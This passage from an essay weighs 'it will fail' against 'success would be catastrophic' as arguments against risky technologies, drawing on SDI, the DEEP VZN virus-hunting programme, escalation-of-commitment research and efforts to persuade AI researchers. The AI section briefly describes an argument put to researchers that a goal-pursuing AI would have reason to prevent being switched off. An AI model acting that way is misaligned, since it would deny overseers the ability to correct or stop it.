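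The software engineer David Parnas, a long-standing adviser to the US Navy, joined a panel on SDI's computing in 1985 and resigned that June, giving his reasons in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Programmers make large systems reliable by fixing the errors that turn up in use. SDI's software would have to pick out targets that the enemy had designed to confuse it, while the enemy was also attacking the defense system. Its first realistic test would be a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good grounds for trusting the software, not that it would certainly fail.

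In a 1987 essay, *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility*, Parnas argued from the same premise that the project was dangerous. The United States would keep its missiles because it could not trust the shield. The Soviet Union could not be sure that the shield would fail, so it would build more missiles to get through, and the United States would respond in kind. Conceding that the shield was unreliable would not have helped its supporters against this argument, because the unreliability would make both sides keep arming.

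The panel Parnas had left concluded that the software was feasible if designers gave up tight central control and let the parts of the system fight more independently. Parnas thought that dividing the system this way would make it no easier to test. He also recalled colleagues telling him that the government was going to spend the money anyway, so they might as well put it to good use. Like the debating team with a second benefit, they had a reason to continue even if the shield would not work.

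In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society, after reviewing classified work, reported that SDI's candidate lasers and particle beams all needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power output and beam quality before they deserved serious consideration. The group estimated that even in the best circumstances, the country would need a decade or more of research to make an informed decision about whether such weapons could work. It did not assess interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it, which SDI's managers were already turning to for the first stage of the shield.

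A separate argument against SDI concerned what would happen if the shield worked, or half worked. Suppose two countries have 5,000 warheads each, and whichever strikes first destroys nine-tenths of the other's, leaving 500 for retaliation. These numbers are invented, but they show why a limited shield is dangerous. The table gives the number of warheads that would land on a country with a shield:

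| Warheads the shield can stop | If the rival strikes first | If the country strikes first and the rival retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 500 |
| 500 | 4,500 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

With no shield, the country is ruined whether it waits or attacks, so it has little reason to attack. With a complete shield, it is safe if it waits. With the limited shield, it is ruined if it waits for an attack and unharmed if it launches one. If its leaders came to believe war was likely, they would have a strong reason to attack first. The rival's leaders could work this out, which would give them a reason to attack first too.

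A partly effective missile shield can therefore be worse than a failed one or a complete one. It is worse than a complete one only if both sides get complete shields at about the same time, because a country with the only complete shield could attack without fear of retaliation. Reagan acknowledged in his 1983 speech that defences combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive, and he later offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union.

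The table makes a first strike look easier than it was, because both countries kept missiles on submarines that the other could not reliably find. Parnas's argument also counts against the fear of an American first strike, since leaders who cannot trust a shield are unlikely to risk their country on it. Supporters of SDI argued that even a leaky defence would discourage attack, because an attacker could not tell which warheads would get through. That is plausible for a defence around missile silos, which protects a country's ability to retaliate, but less convincing for one around cities, which weakens the other side's ability to retaliate. In 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, proposed deploying a shield only if it could survive an attack and if extra defences cost less than the extra missiles needed to beat them, conditions that ruled out many of the half-working shields critics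 feared.

Many opponents of SDI argued both that it would not protect the United States and that it would make war more likely. Supporters asked why Soviet leaders were so anxious to stop a shield that could not work. The opponents' answer, that even a doubtful or partial shield could be frightening, was good but needed a much longer explanation than the question.

In Moscow, the failure argument did weaken the catastrophe argument, because someone convinced that SDI would fail had less reason to insist that the Americans give it up. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on huge cuts in nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev released from internal exile that December, called SDI a "Maginot line in space". He thought it would be expensive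 and easy to defeat, so the Soviet Union didn't need to delay arms cuts over it. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making an agreement on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI, and in December the two countries signed a treaty banning those missiles. Gorbachev had other advisers and other reasons, so Sakharov's influence is uncertain.

SDI never produced the shield Reagan had asked for. Congress kept granting less money than the White House requested. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping a limited attack of up to 200 warheads, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. In 1993, after the government had spent about $30 billion, the Clinton administration renamed the organisation and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles. Technical difficulties had helped shrink the goal, and the Soviet collapse removed much of the reason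 for pursuing it. Neither argument ended the research, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a new national shield that would include interceptors in space.

### Virus hunting

Critics of DEEP VZN, an American programme to find unknown viruses in wild animals, found it easier to combine the two arguments. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had already funded a similar programme, PREDICT, which ran from 2009 to 2020 and cost more than $200 million. Its teams sampled over 160,000 animals in 35 countries, according to The Intercept's *The Virus Hunters* (2021). GAO's *Virus Field Research* (2024) reports that they identified 1,173 viruses, 958 of them new to science.

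In October 2021, USAID announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million project led by Washington State University. The project would look for unknown coronaviruses and unknown relatives of the Ebola and Nipah viruses. The university planned to collect around 480,000 samples and find as many as 12,000 new viruses, according to The BMJ's *US quietly terminates a controversial $125m wildlife virus hunting program* (2023). It would then identify those that posed a significant pandemic threat.

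Some biologists had long argued that such a catalogue would not help predict or prevent a pandemic. Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen wrote in Nature in 2018 that broad surveys of animal viruses would be of "little practical value" against emerging diseases, as quoted in KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance*. Many viruses evolve so fast that researchers would have to repeat the surveys continually. The three biologists wanted to spend the money on watching for new infections in people. Theirs was a failure argument about whether the result would be worth the cost, since they did not doubt that virus hunters could find viruses.

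Holmes later gave more detailed reasons in *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?* (Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes, 2021). The paper argues that forecasts of which viruses will infect people mostly reflect which animals scientists have studied. Between 2008 and 2020 the number of known fish viruses rose tenfold, while the share known to cause disease fell from about 90% to under 20%, probably because researchers had begun to sample healthy fish. One public tool for ranking viruses by risk placed a coronavirus 21st, although scientists had only fragments of its genome, all from a single study.

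Dennis Carroll, who designed PREDICT, told The Intercept that this criticism was legitimate but missed the point of the programme. He hoped to forecast where new diseases were most likely to emerge, so that people there could change risky habits. He admitted he probably should not have called it PREDICT.

Kevin Esvelt, who later warned about mirror bacteria, feared what would happen if the virus hunters succeeded. Thousands of scientists can now construct a virus from its published genetic sequence. A public, ranked list of the most dangerous viruses and their sequences would show people who wanted to start a pandemic which ones to build. Carroll replied that the sequences of dangerous viruses were already available, so misuse did not depend on finding new viruses.

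There is some tension between Esvelt's argument and Holmes's. If nobody can tell which animal viruses threaten people, a ranked list would be a poor guide for terrorists as well as for health officials. But to prevent a natural pandemic, health officials would have to identify the particular virus that was going to jump to people, out of an estimated 631,000 to 827,000 undiscovered viruses that could. An attacker would need only one that spreads. If five viruses on a list each had an even chance of being able to cause a pandemic, the chance that at least one could would be 97%. So a list could endanger people even if it were too unreliable to protect them. If the rankings were little better than guesses, though, both the benefit and the danger would be small.

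Other critics feared that someone would be infected during the search for viruses. Thiravat Hemachudha's team in Thailand collected bat samples for American programmes, including PREDICT, for about ten years. Bats repeatedly bit the researchers, and in 2016 one worker stuck herself with a needle while drawing blood from an animal. None reported falling ill, but Thiravat gave up the work in 2021 because he thought it too dangerous, according to The Washington Post's *Research with exotic viruses poses threat of a deadly outbreak, scientists warn* (2023). In 2012 an American researcher spent 14 days in hospital with Sosuga virus after an expedition to Sudan and Uganda.

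The virologist Jesse Bloom both doubted the programme's value and feared an accident. If a newly found virus cannot infect people, he told The Intercept, it doesn't help anyone predict the next pandemic. If it is the next pandemic virus, bringing it to a laboratory could start the pandemic. These claims are consistent because they apply to different viruses. But the argument leaves out some possible benefits, such as learning about a virus's more dangerous relatives, and researchers can reduce the danger by killing the virus before they transport it.

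### How DEEP VZN ended

Esvelt was due to testify to a House committee on 8 December 2021. When two White House officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, learned what he would say, they advised USAID's head, Samantha Power, to shut the programme down. On the day of Esvelt's testimony, the White House science adviser, Eric Lander, happened to tell a private commission on biological threats that nobody knew how to recognise when an animal virus was ready to infect people. Security officials were therefore telling Power that the programme was dangerous while a prominent geneticist in the same administration publicly doubted its purpose. She promised a review, and in 2022 USAID twice told its partners not to collect samples until it had re-examined the safety rules, as The BMJ reported.

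The Republican senators James Risch and Lindsey Graham wrote to Power in November 2021 that there was little evidence PREDICT had made Americans safer. Three months later they asked her to stop all work on DEEP VZN, partly because they thought USAID had too little control over the organisations it paid. Risch also put a hold on the funds, using the customary power of senior members of the foreign relations committee to block aid spending.

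U.S. Right to Know's *Could our nation's newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?* describes documents, obtained by a campaign group, that show the safeguards USAID added to its plan. The revised plan ruled out growing new viruses from the three families. Researchers would inactivate samples as soon as possible and were barred from ranking viruses by their risk of starting a pandemic. They could still publish genetic sequences, which other laboratories could use. The ban on ranking dealt with part of Esvelt's objection that success would be catastrophic, but it also strengthened the argument that the programme would fail, because it made the programme less useful for its original purpose.

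Tom Kawula and Guy Palmer, who led the work at Washington State University, defended it in The Spokesman-Review's *Under pressure from Risch and others, Biden administration terminates WSU-led virus research*. They said most samples would have come from dung or other sources that did not require catching animals, and the programme would have trained laboratories in poorer countries to do such work safely. Palmer added that other countries might carry on anyway, with lower standards. As an example of the value of early warning, he said South African scientists had identified the omicron variant of COVID-19 shortly before the United States confirmed its first case. That discovery came from monitoring infections in people, which Holmes and his colleagues had recommended instead.

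In May 2023 Risch (2023) wrote to Power that, despite the safeguards, he still doubted both USAID's oversight and whether the programme was an effective use of foreign aid. He added that virus hunting was unlikely ever to be a proper job for a development agency. In July USAID began telling Senate staff that it was closing DEEP VZN. The university and its partners had spent about $7.6 million, but fieldwork had not begun.

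USAID attributed its decision to end DEEP VZN to "the relative risks and impact of our programming", which covers both arguments. Matheny thought the agency had probably concluded that the risks exceeded the benefits, and he credited press scrutiny and safety concerns as well. Kawula blamed politics, saying people had confused DEEP VZN with PREDICT, which had sent some of its money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Risch claimed some of the credit in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program*, where he said he had placed a hold on all of DEEP VZN's funding.

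Nobody outside USAID can say which argument decided the matter, but the order of events gives some indication. Fear of a catastrophe prompted the White House warning, and safety reviews then kept the researchers out of the field. By the spring of 2023 USAID had an answer to several of the safety objections, but not to the complaints that the work was not worth paying for or that a development agency should not be doing it. So the failure argument may have mattered more at the end than at the beginning. Risch's hold also put pressure on USAID whether or not he had persuaded anyone there, so the case is only partly an example of persuasion.

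In April 2024, after the programme had closed, auditors at GAO judged virus hunting more favourably than most of its critics had. They found that it had some predictive value, citing a 2016 paper that warned that bat viruses similar to SARS could cause another outbreak. They also concluded that computer models of disease need field samples. But they found it hard to show that the research had prevented anything, and federal agencies had different rules for reporting researchers' infections.

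### When to use separate speakers

The critics of DEEP VZN did not need to agree with one another. Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen co-wrote *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2*, a well-known 2020 paper that found a laboratory origin for COVID-19 implausible. Many people who feared virus hunting, however, suspected that a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic. A joint statement making both arguments would probably have lost some signatures from each group, but by speaking separately, they could all tell officials what they believed.

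Separate speakers are also better when the arguments require different expertise. An evolutionary biologist can explain why a virus catalogue would be a poor guide to the next pandemic, but has no special authority on terrorism. Similarly, a critic who is convinced that a project is impossible can't sincerely warn about its success, and should leave that warning to someone who thinks success is possible. A campaign that assigned people claims they don't believe would be dishonest, and if this came out, the proposer would have good reason to distrust all its speakers.

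Having different critics make the two arguments doesn't remove a real contradiction between them. A project's supporters can still quote one critic against another, as SDI's did. Each critic should know what the others are saying and be ready to explain how the claims fit together, or admit that they don't.

One person can make both arguments if the danger doesn't depend on the project working well, as in Parnas's case, or if they treat failure as likely but not certain. The scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 put both arguments in one report. One speaker may even be better than two when a single official has to weigh everything, because that speaker can say both how likely success is and how bad it would be.

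Someone who makes both arguments risks having an exaggeration in one discredit the other. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, told U.S. Right to Know that virus-hunting programmes posed "potentially existential risks" and had no practical civilian benefits. These claims are consistent, but an official who knew of even one benefit, such as the 2016 warning about bat viruses, would have a reason to doubt Ebright about the risks too. He could more safely have said that the benefits were too small to justify the danger.

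## Which argument is the proposer more likely to accept?

A proposer may reject a sound, carefully worded argument because they don't want it to be true. To accept that their project will fail, they usually have to admit that they misjudged the problem and spent years and money on something that won't work. The catastrophe argument reflects better on their competence, because it assumes that they will solve a problem others may think impossible. But to accept it, they have to give up the goal itself, and perhaps admit that they have been working towards a disaster.

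Giving up the goal can be painful. Grace describes some of the reasons people resist slowing AI down even when they fear it. Understanding minds well enough to build new ones is a deep and interesting project, and some people hope that advanced AI will arrive in time to save their own generation from death. An official who only funds a project has less at stake and can usually accept either argument without giving up a life's work.

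Psychologists have mostly studied the two reactions separately, the first in experiments on failing investments and the second in experiments on frightening messages. None of the experiments described below put both arguments to the same people, so any comparison of the two arguments is indirect.

### Attachment to a failing project

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because much has already gone into it. In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 students played the part of a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others learned that a previous officer had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had made the first choice gave that division more than those who had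 inherited it (d = 0.49, or about half a standard deviation), and they gave it the most when it had done badly.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 American adults online. These are the average amounts, out of $20 million, that participants gave to the division chosen first:

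| | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
| The division had done well | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| The division had done badly | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

In the replication, people again favoured their own choice, by nearly as much as in the original (d = 0.41). But they gave less to a division that had done badly than to one that had done well, whereas Staw's students had given more. The replication also did not find that responsibility for the choice mattered more after bad results than after good ones.

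Other attempts to repeat the experiment have been less successful. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one with mixed results and one that failed. In the failed replication, 365 people simply invested more in the more promising projects. Dhanda and colleagues also tested the effect of responsibility in a different scenario, a $10 bet on whether a bus would arrive soon, and found no support for it among 568 people.

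These results are mildly encouraging for a critic who argues that a project will fail. They suggest that proposers respond to evidence of failure about as much as newcomers would, although proposers favour their own project more to begin with. Kennedy had not started the nuclear aircraft programme, which made it easier for him to speak of cutting losses.

Earlier reviews reported stronger effects of past investment. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, combined the results of more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people commit more to a failing course of action when they have already spent more time and money on it. They also identified a strong threat to the decision maker's ego as one of the strongest causes. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found that past spending had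 a large effect, especially on information technology projects. These reviews are only as reliable as the studies in them, so the recent failures to replicate are a reason to treat the older figures as upper estimates.

Part of the problem may be how people weigh information. In one series of experiments, people responsible for a failing investment looked for information in much the same way as everyone else, but judged what they found more favourably to the investment. Giving such people more facts may therefore achieve little.

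In four experiments with 714 people in all, Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2017, *Pride before the fall*) found that confidence was associated with escalation when people expected to defend their decisions publicly, but not when they decided in private. For example, they told 105 students that they would have to justify their investment decisions to a group. By the third round, the investment cost €1,000 and had an expected return of only €860. The students' average willingness to continue had fallen from 76% to 27%, but those who were most confident of their answers in a general knowledge quiz were more willing to carry on (d = 0.46).

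The evidence on audiences is mixed. In other experiments, with 3,888 people, decision makers were just as likely to escalate in private as in public. But observers put more trust in those who escalated, and gave them 29% more money to look after. Proposers who stick with a failing project may therefore be protecting a valuable reputation for reliability. If so, a critic has to show them how to stop without looking fickle.

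Simonson and Staw (1992) suggested reducing the threat to decision makers, for example by telling them that the earlier choice was no reflection on their ability or by promising to keep the matter confidential. A critic of a technology could do something similar by pointing to a test result that nobody had when the project began. But too much reassurance might backfire, because other researchers have found that affirming people's good qualities sometimes reminds them of standards they have failed to meet. Another proposal is to make people answerable for how they decide instead of for the outcome. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a 2021 attempt that failed to replicate the original effects of accountability, even though the researchers copied the materials as closely as they could.

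Almost all of this research uses imaginary money. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that hardly any experiments have tested the effect of personal responsibility with real consequences. A student who plays a financial officer for ten minutes has little pride invested in the decision, so the effect could be much larger for someone who has led a laboratory for twenty years. It could also be smaller, because the real leader loses real money by carrying on.

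### Warnings that managers ignore

Information systems researchers use the term "deaf effect" for when someone reports that a project is in trouble and the person in charge carries on regardless. Mark Keil and Daniel Robey described it in 2001 in work on how auditors warn about failing software projects.

In a 2006 role-playing experiment by Michael Cuellar, Mark Keil and Roy Johnson, participants who heard bad news from a credible person thought the warning more relevant, saw more risk in the project and were less willing to continue. In later experiments, Arno Nuijten, Keil and Harry Commandeur found that managers paid more attention to a warning from an auditor they saw as a partner than from one they saw as an opponent.

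The managers in this research had good reason to want accurate news, since they would have to answer for the failure. If even they discount an opponent's warning about their own interests, a proposer is unlikely to pay much attention to an outsider who plainly dislikes the project. Such critics may do better to find someone the proposer already trusts to make the argument. The campaigners against mirror bacteria did this when Relman, a respected microbiologist, visited Glass.

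Insiders are more credible, but may not feel free to speak. *So Am I Dr. Frankenstein?* (Ali, 2024) reports a survey of 600 British and American software engineers, in which projects whose engineers felt able to raise and deal with problems had an 87% higher success rate. This is weak evidence that openness causes success, because the engineers judged their own projects afterwards, and people on a project that is going well have fewer awkward problems to raise. Ali's company also promotes a software project management method that the survey appeared to support.

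### Does fear persuade?

The catastrophe argument is what psychologists call a fear appeal, a message that tries to change people's attitudes or behaviour by describing a danger. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour compared with milder messages or none (d = 0.29), and the researchers found no circumstances in which the appeals backfired.

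The effect was about twice as large when people were also told that they could do something about the danger (d = 0.43, against 0.21 when they weren't). An influential theory by the communication researcher Kim Witte helps explain this. It holds that people who feel threatened try to reduce the danger if they believe they can, but if they feel helpless they try to reduce their fear instead, by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. Tannenbaum and colleagues' results support the first part of this theory better than the second, since frightening messages still helped a little when they offered no remedy.

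The obvious remedy for a proposer is to stop, but whether stopping feels useful depends on what the proposer expects others to do. A researcher who believes that a rival will finish the work anyway is like Witte's helpless reader. A critic can make stopping seem worthwhile by offering a joint commitment by several laboratories, or a related project that uses the same skills. Ordinary synthetic cells were such a project for Adamala and Glass.

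Most of the messages in the meta-analysis were about health, and the people reading them were themselves at risk. A smoker can protect their own lungs by quitting, whereas a scientist who gives up a promising project bears the whole loss and may share only a tiny part of the benefit. Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended doing something once rather than repeatedly. Quitting a project takes one decision, but a scientist has to keep deciding to stay out of the field while colleagues win prizes in it.

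On this evidence, people who chose a project and have defended it publicly probably resist the argument that it will fail most, and those who inherited it or only pay for it resist it least. If the first group have something else worth doing, they may more readily accept the argument that success would be catastrophic, because they can do so without thinking themselves incompetent. This is a guess, because the people in these experiments were mostly not technologists and had not spent their careers on what they were judging.

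### What happens when people argue with AI researchers

More direct evidence comes from AI. In 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Gates asked when they expected very general AI and then put two arguments to them. One was that designers may be unable to specify what they really want from a powerful system. The other was that a system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

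Of the 86 who answered a follow-up survey some months later, about half said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. Gates had no comparison group, and people who agree to such an interview may be more open-minded than their colleagues. They may also exaggerate how much a pleasant conversation affected them. If they did, the gap between changing their minds and changing their work is more striking. Grace has noticed the same gap, and thinks many people already accept the danger intellectually and need help organising themselves to act on it.

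Gates and the machine-learning researcher Collin Burns also asked 28 researchers to read and rate several introductions to AI risk. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field, such as a series by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt. They gave lower ratings to more philosophical pieces, including a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. With only 28 readers, it is unclear whether the author or the style made the difference. The result fits research on the deaf effect, in which people listened more to messengers they considered credible.

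Longer arguments have not always been more persuasive. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, estimated the chances of various catastrophes. They worked in teams, read each other's reasoning and could earn rewards for persuading others. Months of debate barely changed either group's estimates. At the end, the typical AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

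The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, who spent eight weeks on the question. At the end, the worried group's typical estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at about 30%, and the worried group put it at about 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful and how quickly society would change. Someone who thinks a technology is centuries away can accept that it is dangerous and still see no reason to stop now.

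These projects tested whether people would change a probability estimate, not whether they would stop doing something. Both took place before much of the recent progress in AI, and few of the forecasters were in charge of an AI project. The participants had already thought about the subject and disagreed, whereas Gates's interviewees had often not met the arguments in detail before, so there was more room to change their minds. Grace suspects that the sceptics who won't change their minds are concentrated in intellectual circles close to the people who worry about AI, and reports having had little trouble discussing the danger with taxi drivers and other strangers. That is only an anecdote, but it fits the difference between the interviews and the tournament.

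### Does urging caution make enemies?

Some people who fear AI have avoided calling for a slowdown because they expect researchers to resent it. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, as predicting that attempts to slow the research through regulation would fail because politicians, businesses and voters like the jobs and cures that science brings. Byrnes thought the attempt would also do harm, by making AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". The writer Scott Alexander has raised the worry that campaigning against AI would look like a betrayal to the people who build it. Many of them are friends of those who fear AI, and he thinks these friendships help to ensure that companies take safety seriously.

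Grace replies that "caution is cooperative". AI researchers presumably do not want to destroy the world, and in her 2022 survey the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would do so at 5–10%. A campaign for caution therefore serves an aim that most of them share. She also argues that researchers have no right to endanger everyone else, so asking them to slow down takes away nothing they were entitled to. They might still punish the people who ask, but she thinks critics should call this a risk of punishment and not describe themselves as traitors. That description may create a grievance where there was none, as may jokingly calling time with friends "cheating on my partner".

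Grace's moral argument is stronger, but Byrnes was predicting how researchers would react, and they can resent a request even if they have no right to. The survey does not settle the question either. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and still oppose a halt because they think the benefits justify the risk or their own work reduces it.

Byrnes and Grace are also talking about somewhat different things. Byrnes was warning about regulation, which would compel researchers to slow down whether they agreed or not. Persuasion leaves the decision with them, so it should cause less resentment. Grace also points out that if safety researchers inside the field would lose friends by asking for a slowdown, someone outside it could ask instead. This protects the friendships, but outsiders may have less influence over the people they are trying to persuade.

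Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, gives advice that allows for both views. He distinguishes extrinsic measures, which constrain AI designers or pay them to behave differently, from intrinsic ones, which make them want to. Extrinsic measures generally assume that designers don't already want to do the right thing. Whether a measure works can depend on how designers react to it. For example, most dog owners obey laws about cleaning up after their pets, though hardly anyone enforces them, but some people think a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more burning, because the act would become a protest against censorship.

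Baum therefore recommends studying the social psychology of AI researchers before trying to influence them. Advocates can send messengers whom the researchers respect, present safe design as appealing, and encourage the profession to expect it of its members. He also includes stigma among the intrinsic measures, but it fits awkwardly there because a researcher who avoids a project because colleagues would disapprove may still want to do it. The research on escalation also gives some reason to avoid threatening people's standing, as stigma does. Stigma may still discourage newcomers, who have no past work to defend.

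Much of Baum's evidence comes from other fields, such as environmental protection, because few people had studied how to influence AI designers when he wrote. His advice is plausible, and the later research on auditors and Gates's reading study support his advice about messengers. Neither shows that a respected messenger could persuade a researcher to abandon a project rather than design it more safely.

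### The Policy Analysis Market

Public anger can stop a project far more quickly than persuasion can. In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new technology for the American military, was preparing a trial of the Policy Analysis Market, an online market based on the work of the economist Robin Hanson. It would have let people buy and sell shares in predictions about world events. If a share pays $1 when a prediction comes true and trades at 42 cents, traders as a group put the chance of the event at about 42%. DARPA hoped that traders would reveal information about terrorism and other threats that intelligence agencies had missed.

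A slide of sample predictions for the market included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. Two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the market at a news conference as a betting parlour for terror. The government cancelled it within days, after hostile news coverage. According to Weijers (2020), in *"Just wrong", "disgusting", "grotesque"*, nobody asked the team to explain itself first.

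Dorgan called the market offensive and "nearly useless". The charge of uselessness was a failure argument, and the team had a reasonable answer to it. Markets of this kind had often predicted American elections better than opinion polls, and a trial would have shown whether they could also predict terrorism. Dorgan's other complaint was that it is wrong to bet on people's deaths. That was an objection to the betting itself, not a prediction of failure or catastrophe, so no trial could have answered it.

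Weijers, who has argued in favour of such markets, thinks officials should treat public disgust as a reason to investigate rather than as a verdict. Disgust may reflect a moral reason that people find hard to put into words, but it can also depend on how someone describes the facts. He illustrates this by adapting an example from Kahneman and Tversky. Suppose 600 people are in danger. Most people prefer a plan that saves 200 of them for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But when told that 400 people will die under the first plan, most prefer the gamble, although neither plan has changed.

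He advises the people behind a new technology to collect the likely objections before they announce it, separate the factual claims from the moral ones, and check the facts. They can then alter the plan, abandon it or go ahead. Critics could do the same with their own arguments, because a proposer who can easily disprove a factual claim has an excuse to ignore the moral claim beside it.

The senators stopped the project without persuading Hanson or DARPA's researchers. They only had to make it too embarrassing for the officials in charge. Few people who believed in the idea changed their minds. Hanson kept defending it in print, and other researchers were still proposing markets to fight terrorism more than ten years later. Embarrassing officials may be enough to stop a project that needs government money, but it would be less effective against a technology that its supporters could take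 elsewhere. Public anger can also stop a harmless or useful project as easily as a dangerous one, since nobody has to hear the other side.

### Using an argument one does not believe

If proposers accept one argument more readily than the other, critics may be tempted to use it whether or not they believe it. For example, a critic who fears that a machine will work could tell its funders that it won't. Critics could also call a product a threat to civilisation when they think it is merely useless, because that attracts more attention.

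Choosing which true things to emphasise is not dishonest in itself. A pacifist who believes a nuclear-powered bomber will be too heavy to fly well can tell a general so without also arguing that bombing is wrong. The pacifist would be deceiving the general by misstating the evidence or pretending to want a better bomber.

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the philosopher John Rawls discussed how people sometimes argue from beliefs they don't share, to show others what follows from them. He thought this was legitimate as long as they said openly that they did not hold the beliefs they were arguing from. A critic of a technology can do this by saying, "I expect this to work, and that worries me. But your own engineers give it a one-in-twenty chance, and on those figures you shouldn't be paying for it." The funder can then judge the reasoning without being misled about the critic's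 opinion.

Critics are probably tempted to exaggerate more often than to lie outright. In the earlier example, a project costs $10 million and returns $100 million if it works. Suppose a critic thinks it has a 60% chance of failing, and that success would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster costing the proposer $1 billion. The failure argument alone is too weak, because a 40% chance of earning $100 million is worth $30 million more than the project costs. The critic could exaggerate the chance of failure to 95%, but giving both honest estimates is enough, because the risk of disaster turns the expected gain of $30 million into an expected loss of $14 million.

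An honest warning won't always work. The proposer may refuse to believe in the disaster, or may not care about it, and then only the false claim that the project will fail would stop it. A critic convinced that millions of lives are at stake could argue that a lie is a minor wrong by comparison, and many people would lie to a murderer about where the intended victim was hiding.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the person who lies to a murderer knows what the murderer intends, whereas a critic of a technology usually relies on a disputed forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the lie prevents the proposer from finding the mistake, and the public may lose something valuable. The unilateralist's curse applies to critics too. If everyone who privately feared a technology felt entitled to lie about it, the person with the most exaggerated fears would be the most likely to lie.

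Lying also has practical drawbacks. A proposer who believes the false objection may spend another year trying to fix the supposed defect, then ask the critic to support the improved design. The critic must then invent another defect or reveal the real objection to a proposer who now has little reason to listen. The lie would damage other critics' credibility too, making managers less likely to act on their warnings.

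Before using an argument, critics can check whether it is a real reason for their view by asking whether they would withdraw their opposition if the proposer answered it. If they wouldn't, they can still use it, but they should tell the proposer that it is not their main objection. This may make the argument less persuasive, but it saves the proposer from working on an answer that wouldn't change the critics' minds, and it leaves the critics free to raise their real objection later.

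## At what stage of a project does each argument work?

A critic with an honest argument still has to decide when to make it, because the evidence about a project improves over time but the project becomes harder to stop. The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now known as Collingridge's dilemma.

### Collingridge's dilemma

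When a technology is new, people can easily change or drop it, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time the effects are clear, industries, careers and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," a line repeated by a contributor to Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

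Collingridge called a technology "entrenched" once it had become hard to change. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list features that he thought made a technology inflexible, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power and the American space shuttle. Competition makes change even harder, because rivals concentrate on improving the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

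He advised people to keep several options open, to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, and to avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps. Preferring mistakes that are easy to correct is a good principle for power stations, but it offers less to someone who fears a catastrophe, because a society can't learn from a mistake that destroys it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the dilemma is real but often less severe than Collingridge suggested. People can predict harm early when a new technology causes it in a familiar way. The hardest cases are those where the harm happens in an unexpected way. For example, chemists discovered only in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, already in wide use, destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. A critic can therefore make the catastrophe argument early if it rests on known science, as the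 warning about mirror bacteria did.

### How the two arguments age

Collingridge was writing about harm, but timing also affects the argument that a project will fail. After a successful test, critics are left with narrower complaints about cost, reliability or usefulness.

Money already spent also makes the failure argument harder to win, even if the proposer feels no attachment to that money. In the earlier $10 million example, the critic has to show at the start that failure is more than 90% likely. Once $8 million has been spent, the proposer weighs only the remaining $2 million against the $100 million prize, so the critic has to show that failure is more than 98% likely.

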